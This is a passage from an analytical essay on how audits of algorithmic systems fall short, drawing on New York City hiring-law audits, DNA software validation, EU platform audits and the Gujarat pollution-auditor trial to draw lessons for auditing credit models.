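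A bank that buys a credit model may meet the same resistance from its vendor, but it has more data of its own than an employer does, because it collects applicants' financial details to make loans and records who repays. An employer may never learn how a rejected candidate would have performed, and may not keep useful records about the people it hired.

### Inside 116 hiring audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central list and some companies replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

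Some of the organisations were financial firms, including Citizens, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Audits of the software they used to assess job applicants are public, but the tests of their credit models are private.

#### Whose applicants?

About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records, and the data source for the rest was unclear. In one case the auditor used randomly generated applicant scores, so the results showed nothing about the hiring software.

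An audit that uses real records may include little or no data on the employer's own applicants, because the law lets an auditor combine data from many employers that use the same software. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Burlington and Citizens, and think the results probably came from the same analyses. A reader of the Citizens report can't tell how applicants to Citizens fared.

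The same applies to lenders that buy a model. A vendor might combine applications to 20 lenders and report an impact ratio of 0.92. One of those lenders may have a ratio of 0.75 because it has a stricter limit or different applicants.

#### The ratios

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. In Wright and colleagues' earlier collection, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.80. The two figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of all ratios are below 0.80 and an audit contains 20 independent ratios, the chance that at least one is below 0.80 is $1 - 0.96^{20}$, or about 56%. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, especially in small groups. The 53% therefore doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. All of the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

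More than half of the audits also contained a ratio above 1.00, which should be impossible when the comparison group is the one with the highest selection rate. The auditors had evidently used a different comparison group for some ratios, which can change the result. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the third group's ratio is 0.75 compared with the first group but 0.90 compared with the second.

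Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This often removed Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders and Native Americans. Figures for a group can be unreliable if it has few members, but its percentage of the data doesn't show how many it has. In a combined dataset of 100,000 applicants, a group with a 1.9% share has 1,900 members, enough to estimate its selection rate to within about 2 percentage points. Upstart's monitor left out some groups because it couldn't reliably identify their members, which is a better reason.

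In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer first used the software, although the law requires that date. In 62%, they couldn't find the type of job. Without a version number, they often couldn't tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the software or from the applicants.

#### Verdicts

The law doesn't ask for an overall verdict, but some companies gave one. One dashboard marked every result green using only test data. BABL AI, the firm behind the criterion audit, reported that software had "passed" its standards, sometimes when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI reported a failure. This doesn't prove the firm is lenient, since a client might fix a fault before the final report or decide not to publish a bad one, but it does mean that readers can't learn much from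 a pass.

### When applicants don't give their sex or race

Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The law requires the auditor to state how many people the calculation leaves out, but not how many of them the software selected.

Suppose software selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. Another 60 people applied without giving their sex, and the software selected 20 of them. The true ratio depends on how many of those 60, and of the 20 selected, were women.

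| The 60 unknown applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50 of 100 (50%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.90 |
| 30 men, 10 selected; 30 women, 10 selected | 60 of 130 (46%) | 55 of 130 (42%) | 0.92 |
| 30 men, 15 selected; 30 women, 5 selected | 65 of 130 (50%) | 50 of 130 (38%) | 0.77 |
| 20 men, all selected; 40 women, none selected | 70 of 120 (58%) | 45 of 140 (32%) | 0.55 |

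The last row is very unlikely, but the third is plausible and puts the ratio below four-fifths. Both rows are consistent with everything the employer knows. The selection rate for applicants of unknown sex is also a warning, at only 33% compared with 47.5% for those who gave their sex. These applicants differ in some way, and the auditor should find out how.

Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the published audits. For a group with $a$ known applicants, of whom the software selected $s$, they supposed that all $x$ unknown applicants belonged to that group. Its selection rate must then lie between

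$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

They divided these limits by the highest group's reported rate. For the women in the example, the limits are 45/160 and 105/160, so the impact ratio could be from 0.56 to 1.31. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.80.

That is a deliberately extreme assumption, since the same unknown people can't all belong to every group. Assuming instead that unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others lowered the share to 28%. These figures show that many published ratios are much less certain than they appear, but neither is an estimate of how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. An auditor could narrow the range considerably by counting how many of the unknown applicants the software selected.

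For most consumer loans, testers estimate every applicant's race, which avoids missing data but mislabels some applicants. Mortgage applicants, however, can decline to state their race, so the hiring example applies almost unchanged. An audit of mortgage approvals should therefore include a table like the one above.

### What the city did with the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same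 set.

The 17 are problems, not companies, and the Comptroller described them as potential. They concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI, which carries out audits under the law, including all those in which Gerchick and colleagues found duplicated results. DCI therefore has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law, though its account of the figures agrees with DLA Piper's.

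DLA Piper reports that DCWP used neither its own workbook for checking audits nor the help available from the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. The review therefore missed employers that had published none, which may be more likely to have broken the law.

DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and few came. A rejected candidate often has no way of knowing that software played a part. Candidates who wanted to complain had trouble reaching the right office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never got through to DCWP. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it.

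According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of the software. Citing limited resources, it refused to look for breaches that nobody had complained about, and it would not commit to a full investigation of the 17 potential problems. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but with so few complaints and no search for breaches, there would be little evidence even if non-compliance were common.

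The law's requirements remain in force. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the Comptroller's findings among the main developments for employers that use AI. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could supply better evidence but would not correct faulty audits.

Bank supervisors are in a stronger position than DCWP because they examine banks without waiting for complaints and can demand records that DCWP would have to rely on employers to publish. The Comptroller's method would still be useful in finance, because rechecking the same files directly measures how good the first review was. The Comptroller's recheck of 32 files found 17 problems where the first review had found one. Nobody outside the agencies has been able to recheck bank examinations this way.

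### Tests of DNA software

New York's law specifies the calculations but not what counts as a good result. ASB 018, the DNA software standard that Jin and colleagues studied, has the opposite weakness, with ambitious aims but few precise instructions.

The software estimates how strongly a DNA sample, often a mixture from several people, links a suspect to a crime. Before using the software on cases, a laboratory should find out which kinds of sample it handles reliably. Federal judges have excluded results from trial when a sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

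Jin and colleagues found that all five reports could pass as compliant if each requirement was given its most permissive reading and any passage that could satisfy it was counted. But three of the reports predate the standard, which was published in 2020, and only one of the other two claims to follow it. The study therefore shows that what laboratories were already doing would have passed under the standard, not that they exploited it.

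| Stage | What the standard aims for | What the reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tests of the software together with the analyst who chooses its settings | In two reports, the true number of people in each mixture, which analysts have to estimate in real cases |
| Criteria | Acceptable performance, defined in advance | Terms such as "high" and "close"; one laboratory described false negative rates of up to 16% as expected |
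| Tests | Many kinds of sample, and enough of each | Accuracy tests on samples from one person only, although simple two-person mixtures were also suitable |
| Judgement | Limits on which samples the software may analyse | No such limits; some advice to be careful |
| Communication | Enough detail for outsiders to check the work | Samples described as "varying", often without exact ranges |

The gap in scope is serious because analysts often get the number of people in a mixture wrong. In one New York report, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some false negatives followed. A laboratory that tests the software using the true number leaves out one of its most common sources of error.

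The standard allows this because it deals with accuracy in one requirement and with analysts' choices in another. A laboratory can address both by measuring accuracy with the correct settings, then separately changing the settings and noting that the results change. It never has to find out how often analysts' mistakes lead to wrong results. The standard also does not require a laboratory to write down which samples it plans to analyse, so nobody can check whether the test samples were representative.

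A lender that tests its credit model and its income check separately has not measured the error rate of the whole process. Requiring lenders to measure that rate, with staff using the process as they normally do, would correct this.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A laboratory can mix samples from known people, so it always knows the right answer, while a lender knows it only for the loans it made. But a lender may have thousands of those loans to test on, so it has less excuse for a small sample than a laboratory does. One laboratory used a single four-person mixture to check whether repeated runs agreed.

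The sample is also narrow, because all five reports concern the same software, which about 91 American laboratories use. Jin and colleagues think that a reporting template from its developer explains some of the similarities. Some reports also contain signs that the developer did part of the testing. The pattern may therefore reflect the developer's habits as well as the standard's wording.

### Audits of online platforms in the EU

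Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are the closest parallel to a conventional audit by an accountancy firm. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. Unlike New York's law, the Act attaches consequences to the results. According to *Doing Audits Right* (2025), a platform with deficiencies must correct them, document what it did and undergo another evaluation.

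*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024. The accountancy firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The comparison covers duties that depend on how algorithms behave.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
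| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that the platform identified minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of a pending EU investigation |
| Allow no advertising targeted by sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted who was responsible for the data by contract | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with banned keywords |

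The auditors applied very different tests to the same duty. Checking that a button exists is much easier than checking that it changes what people see. If a test relies on stated age, a 14-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult. The EU's audit rules call for relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but set no thresholds, so each auditor decides what is enough.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they couldn't verify something, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If this pattern is general, a careful auditor makes its client look worse than a careless one. But KPMG audited only TikTok among the four platforms, so it's unclear whether the negative conclusions reflect the firm's caution or real differences in what the platforms could show.

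The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure. These methods can show that a control exists and works on the day of the test. But recommendation systems keep learning from new data, so the same control may have less effect a month later.

Solarova and colleagues suggest adding tests with simulated users. To check advertising to minors, an auditor could create accounts for users aged 14 to 17 and others aged 18 to 25, with the same interests, run them for 20 days, and count the advertisements that matched each account's interests.

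This would test what the platform actually does, but their rule for interpreting the result is wrong. They would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless minors see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults. With only a few accounts, even a large difference might not be statistically significant, so a platform that obeyed the law could fail the audit. A better audit would set a maximum acceptable level of personalisation for minors and test enough accounts to tell whether the platform exceeds it.

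The four reports are public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. The reports are also first attempts, and later audits may be better.

Constant change is less of a problem in lending. A credit model usually stays the same until the lender refits it, and an auditor can rerun last year's applications if the lender kept the records. On a social media feed, nobody can recreate the videos that a teenager would have seen last year. Conventional audit methods should therefore work better for a scorecard or a tree ensemble than for a feed, though auditing a lender that uses AI agents may be more like auditing a social media platform.

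The tests for sensitive data that are weak for platforms are just as weak for credit models. Removing race from a credit model's inputs doesn't stop other inputs from acting as proxies for it, just as blocking certain keywords doesn't stop a platform from inferring someone's health from the videos they watch. Insurers could also choose definitions that are easy to satisfy, as platforms do when they rely on users' stated age. If an auditor accepts a doctor's signature as proof that the doctor reviewed a claim, an insurer can pass the audit even if its doctors sign 50 denials in ten seconds.

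## Why audits fall short of what is asked

Many published audits tested too little, judged the results by undefined criteria and led to no action. Critics blame auditors' dependence on their clients, fear of lawsuits, vague rules, a shortage of qualified auditors and a lack of penalties. The evidence is strongest for dependence on clients, because economists have tested it in a randomised trial, though one about factory pollution.

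### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. The auditor knows this, and even an honest auditor may favour the client without noticing.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to cause heavy pollution have had to submit an environmental audit every year since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor. The rules included safeguards, such as barring auditors from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, but neither the plants nor the regulator trusted the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average. Proper sampling and analysis would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

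In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, and about half of them, chosen at random, had to use a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
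- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the two sets of readings agreed. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
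| The same, according to the repeat readings | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of particulate readings were over the limit, while repeat visits found that 59% were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants it had not chosen, so the change can't be due to better auditors.

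The plants also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The four changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each one needs the others. A plant can still bribe an auditor who gets a higher fee if nobody repeats the readings, and even with repeat readings, a reputation for leniency still brings in work if plants choose their auditors.

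Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version of the trial's audit system in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. The system includes random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee and rechecks by academics. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't influence the choice. This shows that a regulator can run such a system, but not that the audit reports are as accurate as those in the trial.

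India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment. But they leave audit fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits assigned by the company. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Would it work for a loan model?

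Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. A pollution reading has a true value that a second team can measure. Parts of a lending audit are even easier to recheck, because a second statistician with the same records should get exactly the same impact ratio. If an auditor falsified three results and another team repeated a random fifth of the work, that team would have about a 49% chance ($1 - 0.8^3$) of rechecking at least one falsified result.

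Other parts of an audit depend on judgement. An auditor can favour a lender by testing the model but not the cutoff, or by choosing a convenient comparison group, and a recheck of the arithmetic would not reveal either choice. The Gujarat remedy would therefore work best after a regulator had specified the tests.

Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from research on two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

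Italian mayors used to choose the auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced that choice with random assignment, which took effect in each town when the current auditor's term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses the staggered dates to compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet done so. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to under 1%. Debt repayments rose by 9% and net budget surpluses by 8%, mainly because towns collected more property tax.

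Those are changes in budgets, so they are only indirect evidence that the audits improved. The effects were larger where the old auditors had seemed most at risk of favouring the mayor. Another version of the study's abstract adds that the effects increased with the auditor's expertise, which Vannutelli takes as a possible sign of a trade-off between independence and expertise. Losing expertise could be a serious problem in lending, where a randomly chosen auditor might never have worked with a credit model. The reform was partly reversed in December 2019, when large municipalities regained the power to appoint the head of their audit committee.

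Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, customers and a fund run by a regulator, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence. They see insurers as natural clients for auditors because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. This argument is less convincing for lending, because an insurer that covers discrimination claims wants fewer claims, and most people whom a model wrongly refuses never sue.

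None of these arrangements would change the checks that banks do most, because validators and internal auditors are employees. In aviation, the US regulator let Boeing employees certify aircraft on its behalf, and Brundage and colleagues cite an internal survey in which 39% of them felt undue pressure from management. Examiners could still help by repeating a random fifth of a bank's validation tests, which would not require changing who pays the validators. The Federal Reserve has instead been telling examiners to rely on satisfactory internal auditors.

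### Evidence a firm creates against itself

If a lender tests its model and finds a gap between groups, the record of that finding could be used against it in court, and the lender can avoid creating that record by not testing. According to *Null Compliance*, New York employers have a strong incentive to stay ignorant because no federal agency has offered a safe harbour, a promise that an audit won't increase the firm's liability.

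Suppose a gap would cost a lender $1 million if someone else discovered it, and the chance of discovery is 10%. Keeping quiet would then cost $100,000 on average, so a lender that cares only about money would disclose the gap only if disclosure cost less. A regulator can change this decision by making discovery more likely or by reducing the penalty for firms that come forward.

There is little direct evidence of how often this fear stops an audit. Few New York employers published an audit, but many may have had other reasons not to. Failing to test can also create legal risk. The main allegation against the student lender Earnest was that it had failed to test its models. Since July 2026, lenders have had less reason to fear federal disparate-impact claims over car loans, which makes testing safer but also makes it easier to skip.

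US lenders often ask their lawyers to commission discrimination tests, because attorney-client privilege can keep the analysis out of court. The underlying loan records have no such protection, so a plaintiff's expert may still be able to repeat the analysis. A bank can show a privileged audit to its supervisor without losing the privilege against others, but the public does not see it.

Regulation B has a separate privilege for "self-tests". It protects the results of a voluntary compliance test if the lender corrects any likely violation and the test produces information that the lender couldn't get from its loan files. The privilege covers sending fictitious applicants to a branch but not comparing approval rates in existing records, which is how most discrimination tests work. The lender also loses the privilege if it voluntarily publishes the results, so the rule discourages audits that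 outsiders could use.

The US Environmental Protection Agency opposed state laws that kept companies' environmental audits secret, and instead reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. A financial regulator could offer lenders similar terms, although private plaintiffs could still use a lender's disclosures against it.

Some proposals would shield a company from liability if it submits to an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people would make almost everyone worse off. The company would be protected without having to fix anything. A narrower rule could stop courts from treating the existence of an audit as proof of wrongdoing, while still letting rejected applicants sue over their rejections.

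### Rules that leave the firm to decide

Audits fall short partly because the rules are loosely worded. New York employers largely decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers their software, and the DNA laboratories could meet their standard by "considering" a problem. This explanation is well supported, because anyone can compare the wording of the rules with the audits it allowed.

Jin and colleagues found several ways that wording weakens an audit. The DNA standard requires laboratories to do "sufficient" studies without defining the term or asking them to define it. Many requirements don't specify who must do the work, so a laboratory might only review a summary of the software developer's own tests. The standard's definition of validation mentions "predetermined specifications", but the standard doesn't require laboratories to write any.

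Loose wording is often deliberate because laboratories and banks differ, and a rule that suits a large bank's tree ensemble may make no sense for a small lender's scorecard. A precise target is also easier to game. If the only test is an impact ratio of 0.80, a lender can adjust its model until the ratio reaches 0.81 and ignore every other problem. Brundage and colleagues add that standards bodies often take years to update a standard, while AI can change within months.

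A rule can leave the number open and still be specific about the work. "The lender shall consider how its cutoff affects different groups" could become:

1. Before testing, write down the smallest acceptable impact ratio and the reason for choosing it.
2. Calculate approval rates at the cutoff actually in use.
3. If a ratio is too low, record who decided what to do and by what date.

A small lender and a large bank could both follow this, and an auditor could tell whether they had. Jin and colleagues similarly recommend that standards specify who is responsible, the minimum work and the intermediate steps. They also want people other than the intended users to help write the standards. Banks know best what is practical, but they also benefit most from flexible standards.

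The same approach would help with scope. A firm that decides a rule doesn't apply to one of its systems could be required to file its reasons with the regulator, who could then check a sample of these filings. The AI Act includes part of this approach. A provider that considers a listed system exempt from the high-risk duties must document its assessment and show it to the authorities on request. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody can judge how well this works.

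### Auditors without licences

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of self-described practitioners, only 37% of whom had ever taken part in an audit. The field has grown since then. A British government study in 2024 counted 524 firms selling AI assurance, 84 of them specialists.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that skilled auditors are scarce mostly because too few clients pay for audits, and that firms train auditors when someone requires and funds the work. They work for the Eticas Foundation, which is connected with audit work, so they have an interest in that conclusion. It is still plausible, since the market for testing consumer products grew similarly. But if a law suddenly required thousands of audits, unqualified firms would take much of the work.

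Low audit prices are a useful warning sign. Gujarat's auditors charged less than the cost of the measurements they reported. A regulator could estimate what it costs to obtain a lender's records, rerun its decisions and test its cutoff, then look closely at any audit sold for much less.

Accreditation is the usual remedy. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered qualifications for auditors of advanced AI, with extra certificates for specialities such as cybersecurity. They also want a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. The US Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and it emerged that its auditor had approved misleading accounts. The board sets standards, inspects completed audits and can bar auditors from the work.

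Accountancy has long had exams and licences, but they did not prevent the Enron scandal. Inspection hasn't solved the problem either. Staff at the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reported that in 2023 they found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. That figure doesn't represent all audits, because the staff select many for review on the basis of risk. A deficiency also means only that the auditor had too little evidence for the opinion, and the accounts may still be correct. Nobody could calculate even a rough figure like this for AI audits, because no one inspects them systematically.

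The 2002 reform also left companies paying their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

Gujarat provides the strongest evidence against relying on accreditation alone. Every audit team there needed members with degrees in chemistry, biology and two kinds of engineering, and had to renew its certificate every two years, yet these auditors still reported many false readings. Some of the same firms became more accurate once their incentives changed, so they evidently had the skills already.

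Liability could give auditors a stronger reason to be careful. Clients, and sometimes investors, can sue an accountant who negligently approves false accounts. An applicant wrongly refused a loan, however, has no contract with the lender's AI auditor and would usually struggle to sue. But Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less money than the companies they assess, so too much liability might lead them to turn down the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful. An auditor may also fear that the company will sue over an unfavourable report.

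One proposal is a safe harbour for auditors who work in good faith and follow recognised methods, as long as someone remains liable for any harm. For AI audits, this first requires agreement on what those methods are. Until then, a company can promise in its contract with the auditor not to retaliate over honest findings, which is easy to do and doesn't require a new law.

### Audits that change nothing

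An accurate audit by a qualified and independent auditor can still have no effect. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a system that a Latin American country used to score the risks facing 3.9 million children. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the system in practice detected poverty, and it often scored children from groups missing from its training data. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but it was never released, and neither was Eticas's audit of a national job-matching system.

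In Buenos Aires, a court ordered technical experts to examine the city's facial recognition system, which could legally search only for fugitives. The experts documented searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022. The court could act on what the experts found, whereas Eticas could only hand over its report.

Two unpublished audits and one lawsuit are too few to show how common either outcome is, but they fit a broader review by Birhane and colleagues, which found that only some AI audits led to accountability. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and concluded that more audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable. They argue that much depends on the institutions around the audit, such as those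 that give outsiders access and oversee the auditors.

Before the trial in Gujarat, the regulator barely read the audits because it considered them unreliable. Plants even went to court, unsuccessfully, to abolish the requirement on the ground that nobody followed up the reports. Yet the regulator acted firmly on violations it could prove, and had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the previous year. More accurate audits therefore gave plants a reason to pollute less. If the regulator had never punished anyone, the same reform might have made the reports honest without reducing pollution.

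An audit with no consequences can also do harm by making a bad system look trustworthy. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund think tank, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu argue that an audit can't be a reliable check unless it is clear who does it, what it covers, why it is done and how. Otherwise a company can advertise that it passed an audit without saying what the auditor tested.

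The DNA standard has already influenced a court. When judges decide whether to admit software results as evidence, many consider whether the method follows a standard. Jin and colleagues cite a federal case, *U.S. v. Anderson*, in which compliance with the relevant standards counted in favour of admitting the evidence. The evidence in that case may have been sound, but compliance can involve so little testing that the judge may have given it too much weight.

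Heavier penalties would make audits matter more, but they would also give firms more reason not to look for problems. One way to manage this conflict is to penalise a missing or dishonest audit more severely than an honest one that finds a problem. A lender that found a gap could have a fixed period to correct it, and face the full penalty only if it did nothing.

### The case for lighter checks

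Some of these shortfalls may come from asking for too much. A bank may use hundreds of models, many of which have little effect on anyone, so a full audit of every one would be wasteful. Risk-based checks let the bank concentrate on models that could do serious damage. Gujarat's scheme was also risk-based and generally exempted plants that discharged less than 25,000 litres of waste water a day.

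Audits also burden small firms proportionally more than large ones, because an auditor needs about as many files to find a common fault at a small lender as at a large one. A sample of 150 applications is under 1% of the total for a lender that receives 20,000 a year, but 7.5% for one that receives 2,000. Brundage and colleagues accept that heavy requirements could lead small companies to abandon useful products, and that demanding more audits than qualified auditors can perform encourages them to cut corners.

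Critics of heavy documentation have some evidence. In the 2026 British survey, far more firms had AI policies than reported ongoing monitoring. This suggests that requiring still more documents may achieve little, though it doesn't show that writing policies took time away from testing. An auditor with two weeks would usually learn more by rerunning old decisions than by reading another policy.

Rudin's argument implies that complex models cannot meet some demands for explanation. If a rule required a bank to explain fully, in simple terms, how hundreds of decision trees produce an estimate, an auditor would have to fail every such model or accept an approximation as an explanation. It would be more honest to ban these models for certain decisions, or to drop the requirement and limit the models' errors. This is no excuse for inaccurate refusal letters, because a lender can test whether it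 has named the principal reasons for a decision without explaining the whole model.

The weak point of risk-based checks is that the firm usually rates the risk of its own systems, and under SR 26-2 a bank bases that rating mainly on its own possible losses. The rating should also depend on how many people a system affects and what they could lose.

Random selection would make a low rating less useful for avoiding scrutiny. Suppose a regulator ordered full audits of 5% of low-tier systems each year. A system in use for five years would have about a 23% chance of selection ($1 - 0.95^5$). No small lender could count on avoiding a full audit, though most would not face one in that time.
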